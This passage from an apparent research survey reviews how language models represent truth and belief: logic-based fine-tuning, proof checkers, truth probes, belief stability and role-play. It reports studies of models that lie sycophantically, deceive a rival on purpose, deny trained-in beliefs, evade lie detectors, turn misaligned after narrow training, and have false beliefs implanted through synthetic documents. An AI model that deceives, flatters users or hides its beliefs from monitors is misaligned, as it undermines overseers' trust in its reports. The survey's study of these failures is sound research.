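In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) taught models to write out a whole philosophical method, that of Navya-Nyaya ("new Nyaya"). Navya-Nyaya is the later form of Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy with roots around 500 BCE, and Gaṅgeśa systematised it in the fourteenth century. It joins logic to the theory of knowledge, so anyone making an argument has to state where its premises come from. Sathish's version has six phases. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own a different pet, either a cat, a dog or a fish. Bob has the dog, and Alice does not have the cat.

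1. *Samshaya*, or doubt: state what is uncertain and why. Several people could own each pet.
2. *Pramana*, or sources of knowledge: sort the evidence into perception (the problem states that Bob has the dog), inference (so Alice doesn't), comparison (this resembles other matching puzzles) and testimony (accepted principles, such as the laws of logic).
3. *Pancha avayava*, the five-part argument: give a thesis (Alice has the fish), a reason (she has neither of the other pets), a general rule with an example (wherever all options but one are excluded, the last one holds, as with the only empty seat on a bus), the application of the rule to this case, and the conclusion.
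4. *Tarka*, or counterfactual testing: suppose Alice does not have the fish. She must then have the cat or the dog, which contradicts the evidence.
5. *Hetvabhasa*, or fallacy checking: look for five kinds of bad reason, including circular ones and ones that merely tend to accompany the conclusion.
6. *Nirnaya*, or ascertainment: label the result as definitive knowledge or as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

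The second phase requires a justification, and the sixth separates knowledge from mere belief. Sathish wrote out 55 problems in this form and used them to fine-tune (train further) an 8-billion-weight model already trained to reason. He reports that the model answered all ten test problems correctly but followed the required format on only four. Some of the other six answers left out the fallacy check or the final verdict.

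The tuned model's score of ten out of ten can't be credited to the method without knowing how the untuned model does on the same problems. Sathish compared the two models in a separate run, and both scored 40 per cent. But that run cut each answer off after 256 tokens, while complete answers averaged more than 3,200, so the tie is not good evidence for or against the method.

The perfect score is doubtful. Sathish's breakdown by type of problem adds up to four correct answers, not ten. His 95 per cent confidence interval for that score, 51 to 100 per cent, is what the standard Wilson formula gives for four out of four. For ten out of ten, it would start at about 72 per cent. The perfect score may therefore cover only the four answers in the right format. At least two of the ten test problems also come from the set of 55 examples.

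A fair test would use new problems and let every model finish its answers. It would compare the tuned model with the untuned one, and with a copy trained on ordinary worked solutions to the same 55 problems. It would also need some problems with too little information to solve, because if every problem has a definite answer, a model could learn to always end with "Definitive Knowledge" without distinguishing knowledge from a guess.

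### Logic as an external checker

Proof assistants apply one epistemic category, validity, from outside the language model. In these programs, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

Recall the invalid argument that John Paul II must be a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and he lives there. In simplified notation, the premises are

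rule : Pope(x) → LivesAtVatican(x), for every x

fact : LivesAtVatican(JohnPaul)

If someone tries to draw a conclusion by applying the rule to the fact, the kernel rejects the step because the rule requires a proof of Pope(JohnPaul) and the fact is a proof of something else. The kernel would accept the argument that all toasters are time machines, because the conclusion follows from the absurd premises and the kernel doesn't check plausibility. Users rarely write out every elementary step. Instead, they use commands called tactics to search for the steps, and the kernel checks the result.

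In 2026, this kind of checking let AI agents complete enormous proofs. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes dozens of agents writing the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

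A model could produce these valid proofs without representing validity. Suppose only one in a hundred of its attempts at some step is valid, and it cannot distinguish the valid attempts from the invalid ones. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes the checker is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent. The finished proof would contain only valid steps because the checker rejects the others.

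Blind guessing could not have produced either proof, because there are far too many possible sequences of steps. The models must have been good at choosing which steps to try. But they could have chosen based on what proofs usually look like, or which lemmas tend to help, rather than on what follows from what. It would be more informative to look at the steps a model proposes before any checking, and especially at whether it rates valid steps above invalid ones that look equally natural.

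The division of labour resembles those in de Kleer's truth maintenance system, where a separate problem solver drew the inferences, and in the training by Hu and colleagues, where a program marked every answer. In both the puzzles and the proofs, formal logic provided a reliable way to check answers, which has helped language models more clearly than sorting inferences into types. But this checking works only for claims that someone can state formally. A kernel can check that "Pip is a bird" follows from "all penguins are birds" and "Pip is a penguin", but it can't check whether Pip is a penguin.

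### Proposals for an explicit knowledge layer

For most everyday questions there is no such judge. A language model may recall one sentence, infer the next and guess the one after that, and all three can sound equally confident. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, argue that larger models and more data will not solve this problem, because neither the model nor its user explicitly keeps track of which sentence is which. They propose an "epistemic control loop" that would run alongside an ordinary language model and do four things:

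- estimate from the model's activations, and from agreement between repeated answers, whether it is recalling or improvising;
- detect signs that its reasoning is becoming unstable;
- respond by slowing down, checking the answer or going back over earlier steps;
- store the conclusions it reached with little sign of instability, and flag later contradictions.

They present no experiment, and they describe the instability signal as a promising hypothesis rather than a validated diagnostic. The design depends on this signal, since a loop that cannot distinguish recall from guesswork would slow the model down at the wrong moments. The memory is supposed to catch unjustified reversals, but a model is right to change its answer after learning something new. To separate justified from unjustified reversals, the memory would have to record the reasons for each conclusion, as Doyle's system did,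 but the proposal mentions only minimal information about the conclusions themselves.

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, wants to move beliefs out of the model's weights and into a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "Andrea likes Ferrari". Each statement would carry a credence and a record of its source. Logical relations between statements would then limit the credences. If A entails B, then

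P(A) ≤ P(B).

If a vision system gives 0.9 to "this is a cup" and 0.6 to "this is a container", its credences are incoherent, because every cup is a container and the second number should be at least as high as the first. A correction layer would move them to the nearest consistent pair, which by squared distance is 0.75 for both. This makes the credences coherent but doesn't necessarily make each one more accurate. If the object is a cup, the correction makes the first credence less accurate by lowering it from 0.9 to 0.75.

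Soru's main example is a security camera that sees a person with a box at the gate at 22:04. To judge whether the person is a burglar or a courier, the system combines the local burglary rate from the police, the delivery hours from the carrier and the household's record of its orders. If the household cancels an order, one credence changes, the conclusion changes with it, and anyone can look up why.

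Soru goes further and conjectures that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence unless their knowledge takes the form of distinct propositions with coherent credences. He says a pure language model would refute this if its credences stayed coherent when someone reworded or translated the question, and if it could combine evidence across all the cases a claim covers. But he allows that a model's weights might already contain the required structure. If they do, the conjecture could be true without giving any reason to think that more capable models need a separate graph.

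The main reply to such proposals draws on the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made short-term gains, and then lost to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Language models fit this pattern because they don't need the hand translation that older symbolic programs did. Soru's graph would require some of that work again. One of Soru's examples is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, which language models often get wrong. His solution works because someone has entered the rule that a car wash and the car it washes must be in the same place. A later model might learn this without being given the rule.

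The reply is strongest against layers meant to make models more capable, and weaker against the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose main concern is that users cannot tell a guess from a well-supported answer. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors sound just as confident as before. Lean is also hand-built structure, and it became more useful as general training improved the models that write Lean code. It works because it can reject a bad step regardless of the model's internal state. The control loop would have to rely on signals from inside the model, so its value depends on whether those signals separate knowledge from guesswork.

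## Do models mark true statements differently from false ones?

A monitor like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose needs a signal inside the model that is related to whether a claim is correct. The simplest candidate is a difference between the model's activations on true and false sentences. Researchers found such a difference within a year or two of looking, and since then they have mostly tried to determine what the difference tracks.

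### The first searches

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false using a language model's activations. This classifier did better than methods that relied on the model's output. But it was trained on labelled examples, so people had to know which of those statements were true.

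Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". Exactly one of the two is true, even if nobody knows which. If a probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, the two numbers should add up to 1. The method looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

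(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would incur no penalty from the first term. The pair (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0.01, (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25, and (0.9, 0.9) has 1.45. The method also removes the average difference between "yes" and "no" statements before fitting the probe, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

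Properties other than truth can satisfy this loss. Suppose each question comes with the opinion of someone called Alice. A probe that gives 1 to the statement Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, even if Alice is always wrong. So does a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 when the question mentions a bird and to 0 when it doesn't, with p⁻ = 1 − p⁺. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) is the main statement of this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats it, noting that the most prominent feature left after removing the yes/no difference need not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true", because swapping the labels on a perfect probe leaves the loss at zero.

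In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used short, unambiguous statements, labeled true or false, about cities, Spanish–English translations and the sizes of numbers. They computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. This direction worked about as well as a trained classifier and generalized from one set of statements to another. Shifting activations along it changed the model's judgments.

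A probe might do well on such simple sentences by picking up their wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training classifiers on the text alone. These classifiers reached 97 to 99 per cent on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those sets shows very little. Transfer between sets is much better evidence. Text classifiers trained on statements about cities, with their negations, got 50 per cent on negated translations, which is chance. The published probes got 96 to 99 per cent, so they were reading something in the activations other than the wording.

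### Negation

Negated sentences such as "Paris is not in Japan" are a harder test for a truth probe. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did not generalise to negated statements.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation the same year. They modelled the activation on a statement as

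a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for that set of statements, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G marks truth in general. The direction t_P marks the product of truth and polarity, which is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Japan. In these examples, t_P therefore marks whether the city and country match, whatever the sentence asserts about them.

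On affirmative statements, truth lies along t_G + t_P. On negated ones it lies along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer, a probe pointing along the affirmative direction also ranks negated statements correctly. If t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found both cases in one model. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning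 they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones.

These early-layer probes had an AUROC near 0 because they separated true negated sentences from false ones almost perfectly but scored the false ones higher. For example, if two true statements score 0.2 and 0.3 and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.9, every true–false pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0. Reversing the scores makes it 1.

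By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well, and the relative shares of the two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. Their shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and after that t_G had the larger share. It looks as if the model first detects that Paris and Japan don't match and only later processes the "not".

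In some models, the recovery may happen deeper or not at all. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a model with 1.5 billion weights halfway through its 28 layers. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. A direction built from both kinds reached 0.95 on the negated ones, so the information was present at that depth.

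Training on both affirmative and negated statements has largely fixed the problem with negation for simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) used statements about cities and translations, with their negations, to fit a direction in Qwen3-32B that scored 1.0 on both kinds. On 200 other statements, its median AUROC across 15 versions of the model was 0.96. But when the threshold let only 1 per cent of false statements pass as true, it classified just half of the true ones as true. Negation also remains a problem in harder material. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that negation and a change of corpus cause failures on medical questions, while a change of register does little harm.

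### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Statements about cities and translations cover only a narrow range of what can be true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected statements of five broader types, with about 1,200 for each of the first four types and 4,000 for the fifth.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
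| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Lying to a jury is wrong | Lying to a jury is not wrong |

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science question, then asked it again after a user with an impressive biography had endorsed a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest. Because a true statement then broke the instruction, they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

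Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, and a probe trained on the inverted lies scored 0.28 on ordinary truths. A single probe trained on the five types and both kinds of lying together did well on all of them.

The labels matter for the inverted lies. A probe that read literal truth, unaffected by the pretence, should have scored close to 0 on them, because every label was reversed. A probe that read whether the model was doing what the user expected should have scored close to 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. The probe trained on everything can't be reading literal truth throughout either, since it has to put true statements on one side in ordinary contexts and on the other under the pretence. (Many lie-detection probes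 also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.)

The gap on sycophantic lies is harder to dismiss, because the labels there are based on the model's own first answer. Part of the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it.

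Earlier researchers had found that truth directions from different tasks are nearly at right angles, and some took this to mean that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues argue that the usual measure of angle is misleading. They compare two probes, a and b, by

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test statements, a table of how much they vary in each direction and together. This gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. Take a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and suppose that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look opposed. The weighted similarity is 0.998, because in practice only the first axis affects the scores.

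Across pairs of training and test sets, this similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is a good reason to distrust right angles between probes as evidence of separate notions of truth. The result is weaker evidence about how models represent truth than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is accurate and another gives nearly the same scores, the second will be accurate too. The relationship also held in simulated data, with an R² of at least 0.95 for all five distributions tested.

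Their main conclusion is that general and specialised truth directions coexist. To separate them, they trained a probe on all the sets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate on every set. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one set but were near chance on the rest.

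They then steered an 8-billion-weight model along both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable it made the correct answer than a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The specialised directions raised the log of the probability ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the correct answer's odds by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. One possible reason is that the questions were all factual, while the general direction also carried variation from sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction alone lowered the ratio even more. Another is that the general direction is a blend of specialised ones, and a probe can read this blend but the model doesn't use it.

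Both effects are small, and they changed the model's confidence more than its answers. A truth marker in the full sense would have to be general and also be used by the model, and neither kind of direction met both conditions. The specialised directions had some influence on the answers but didn't generalise. The general direction did, but it didn't help.

### Truths the model has to work out

Most of these statements are things a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take calculation, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes could detect truth much later in the network for these than for simple facts, and less clearly. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can just check each city, scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached only 0.82.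 Probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums.

But the separation between facts and sums isn't complete. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on facts about cities, which share nothing with the sums except being true or false. The results on longer problems may be weak only because the model hadn't worked out the answer by the final full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could solve these problems, and a model that writes out its steps would have more opportunity to work them out.

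The prompt also affects the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the original. The angle alone is weak evidence, given the problems with ordinary cosines, but the original probes also performed much worse in some layers. The question did improve transfer from two-step sums to facts about cities, where probes scored 0.96 with it but did poorly without it.

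### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes have to place a statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) added a third option, "neither". A statement counts as true for a model if the model's stored information supports it strongly enough, false if that information supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both lack enough support.

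The researchers built about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, half of them negated. Each statement was true, false or neither. For the "neither" group, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them. They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their method trains one probe to pick out true statements, one for false and one for neither, then combines the three. It uses every word of the statement instead of only the last, and learns which positions are useful for the classification.

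Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as "true" or "false", even when they had the option to abstain. The three-way probe did better and transferred better between topics. Steering along its "true" direction favoured correct completions over random ones by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the difference-of-averages direction that Marks and Tegmark used.

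Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites inside the models, because the "true" and "false" directions don't point in exactly opposite ways. The third group, invented statements, may be part of the reason. If true statements were at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), truth and falsehood would be exact opposites. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to "true" would be (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for "false" would be (−1.5, −0.5), so their cosine would be −0.8 instead of −1. The finding is better evidence that invented statements lie off the line between true and false than that truth and falsehood aren't opposites.

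It is also unclear what the third signal represents. It may mark a lack of information, or it may mark strange words, which all the invented statements contain. Testing the model on true but obscure statements about real places would help to decide. "Neither true nor false" here describes the model's information, and a person who calls the sentence about Staakess false because no such city exists isn't obviously wrong.

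### When the probe and the answer disagree

When a probe reads "true" but the model answers "false", the disagreement can often be explained by a difference in accuracy rather than by deceit. Kevin Liu and colleagues compared probes with answers in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) and found that the probes were often better calibrated where the model was uncertain, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

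Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied false answers that a model gave on purpose, or at least because it was trained to. The model saw a secret bit, 0 or 1, and earned rewards for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. One trained version of Gemma-2-9B gave the rival a false answer every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score didn't show that the model had hidden the truth.

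With the ally, the true bit and the answer the task called for were always the same, so the training data could not determine which one the first probe would track. With the rival, they were opposites. In another model, two probes that both made no errors on conversations with the ally scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with the rival. The second probe's success is limited evidence because it trained on about twice as many examples and may have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, which stated it.

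Probes are less reliable when the truth isn't in the prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they denied, and verified those beliefs using the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations had done well on models that were merely told to lie, especially the more capable ones, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish what the model takes to be true.

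### Is this the analytic–synthetic distinction?

Philosophers distinguish analytic from synthetic truths. For Kant, a judgment is analytic if the concept of its subject already contains its predicate, and synthetic if the predicate adds something. Amouhadi (2026), in *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, gives Kant's examples: "All bodies are extended" is analytic and "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic. This distinction differs from the one between what people can know without experience and what they can know only through it, although *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) notes that the two can be combined into four types. It is not always clear whether a sentence is analytic or synthetic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, describe Rudolf Carnap's view that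 this depends on a decision about how to use words. For example, "No mammals live in water" could be a rule about the word "mammal" or a false claim about whales.

The five types that Ying and colleagues tested don't follow Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. Their definitional and logical statements are mostly analytic and their empirical ones synthetic, but they class "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" as a definition, although chemists had to discover it. "Peter Pan can fly" is true only within a story. The types are closer to subject matters, and subject matter makes a difference even among plain facts. Vicidomini fitted separate truth directions for 33 relations, such as a country's continent or a person's mother tongue. The directions differed between relations, and the pattern of differences was similar across 14 small models. A gap between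 definitional and empirical truth would therefore count as evidence for Kant's distinction only if it were larger than the gaps between empirical subjects.

The gap looks small so far, since transfer from definitions to facts scored 0.99. The clearer divide is between statements a model can recall and statements it has to work out, which doesn't match Kant's divide. "A triangle has three sides" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both easy to recall, while "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" takes calculation. A probe may even respond more to how easily a model recalls a statement than to whether the statement is true.

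A model could mark analytic and synthetic truths in the same way and still record separately what makes them true, so good transfer doesn't show that models lack the distinction. To find that record, researchers would need to train a probe on true statements alone to separate the analytic from the synthetic, with the vocabulary held fixed, as in "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Some bachelors are unhappy". They could also test behaviour. A model that draws the distinction should treat a report of a married bachelor as a probable misuse of the word, but a report that every bachelor in the world is happy as a doubtful claim made in correct English.

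## Do models have stable beliefs of their own?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without finding anything that counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should have learned. A state that marked how often people repeat a claim would fail on a list of popular myths.
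- Coherence: the state respects logic and ignores wording. It fails if it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or if its verdict changes when "the cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same state, read in the same way, works across subjects. A direction that marks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails.
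- Use: the model relies on the state to produce its output. Suppose a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks what to take out in the rain. If the model still prefers the umbrella to a newspaper, it probably wasn't using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to explain why models succeed. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe falsehoods, but decided that this would be much harder to test. They require uniformity partly for the researcher's convenience, and accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no single probe could follow and still have beliefs in some sense. The use requirement is hard to check because a belief's effect depends on the system's aims. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one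 both do better with true beliefs, but they give opposite answers.

The truth directions described so far are accurate on simple facts, and training on negated sentences removes most of their incoherence there. They are only partly uniform, since they transfer well between kinds of fact but poorly to longer sums and lists. The evidence that models use these directions is the weakest, because steering along the most general one made correct answers slightly less likely.

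Coherence also concerns how beliefs fit together. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, would call the Oslo belief less stable. They paired each belief P with every other statement x that the model didn't reject, and applied a probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of pairings in which the probe's score stays above the model's threshold for belief. Across 12 models, a model's average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

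The probabilities behind these scores were almost never exactly coherent, and at most 0.21 per cent of pairs passed every test. But making a typical pair coherent took an adjustment of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject. People's probabilities aren't exactly coherent either, so this seems close enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition.

The stability scores are harder to interpret. In the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true and x is not false. Suppose P has a 0.6 chance of being true and an unrelated x has a 0.3 chance of being false. "Given x, P" then has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of being true, so an irrelevant x can push P below a threshold of 0.45.

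The link with behaviour is also weak. When researchers challenged models three times about pairs of beliefs held with similar confidence, the less stable belief shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36.

### What changes during a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief also has to last. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights. They gave it yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. A probe trained on general science questions separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Then they told the model that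 it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The probe now scored wrong answers higher than right ones, so the probe may have learned which answer the situation called for instead of which was true.

The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to follow the truth in both settings. Then they replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether Gemma was conscious. In the other, Gemma praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The new probe still scored right answers higher than wrong ones on general science questions, but it did the reverse on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general science.

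Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that this is a change of belief. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The readings changed much less after the model had written a science fiction story, where the pretence was explicit. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't changed.

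The probe may also have learned to track what the current speaker sincerely believes. On opposite day, the speaker says false things without meaning them, but the character in the chakra conversation means them. A probe for sincere belief would therefore classify the opposite-day training examples correctly and still flip in the later conversations. Either way, a monitor built on such a probe would give wrong results in a long conversation. Steering has a similar problem, since the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

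The shifts were weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and small in one with 4 billion. This seems to conflict with *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), which tested 18 models and found that bigger ones tended to go along less with claims in the prompt, such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London." But both findings could hold if larger models are better at rejecting a stray false claim and also better at staying in character.

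Measures of behaviour often do not distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has started playing a role. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts any change in a model's stated belief or actions after it has processed more text, whether or not anyone was trying to persuade it. Both cases would meet this definition.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 statements to treat as true before asking about real facts. The statements were either familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then measured the share of true statements that a model had accepted before but now called false or "neither".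 For facts about cities, the median across 21 models was 27 per cent after the fiction and just over 50 per cent after the invented names. The unfamiliar statements therefore disrupted more of the models' earlier judgements, even though they were not about the real cities.

The researchers also ran a version with probes, in which they relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. Fewer than 8 per cent of beliefs changed. But the researchers never showed the model the 100 statements, so its internal state could not change, and the experiment can't establish that the models' internal beliefs stayed firm while their answers changed. A better comparison would apply one fixed probe to the activations before and after the model reads the statements.

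### Playing a role and holding a view

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters whose beliefs differ from ours. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, should accept that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. For each of 15 characters, they collected two sets of 120 claims on the same topics, all false today. The character would have believed the claims in the first set and rejected those in the second. If role-play just made every false claim seem more plausible, both sets should gain plausibility equally.

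The researchers tried several ways of producing the characters in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. They also trained copies of the model on 300 answers written in character. In a more thorough method called character training, they wrote down each character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted that outlook, and then trained the model on self-descriptions in character.

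For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model malicious on many unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers measured beliefs with a truth probe scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also inserted false claims into the model's responses, then either said "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

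| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims the characters believed. The last row shows the rise for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The 0.124 figure needs care because the paper gives the same number elsewhere for how much more the believed claims rose than the rejected ones at an earlier layer. At the layer used for the misaligned model, that gap was 0.201.

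Ordinary role-play therefore looks shallow. The copies trained on answers in character played their parts convincingly, but usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. They defended the characters' beliefs 14 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for claims the characters would have rejected. Character training had a larger effect, making the model defend false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did. The character-trained model's truth score moved less, however, so the probe and the behavioural test don't measure quite the same thing.

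When the model played a role, the readings from Sturgeon and colleagues' probe mostly stayed the same, while those from Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed. This may be because Sturgeon and colleagues scored whole statements with a probe trained on plain text, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers to questions. It may also be because Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that led the model to a new position over several turns, while a prompt only specifies the character. Running both probes on the same conversations would help to separate these explanations.

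### Implanting a belief

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs are stable by giving it a new one and checking how well it holds. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where it was true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages, and compared this method with two others, a persuasive prompt and a direct edit to the weights.

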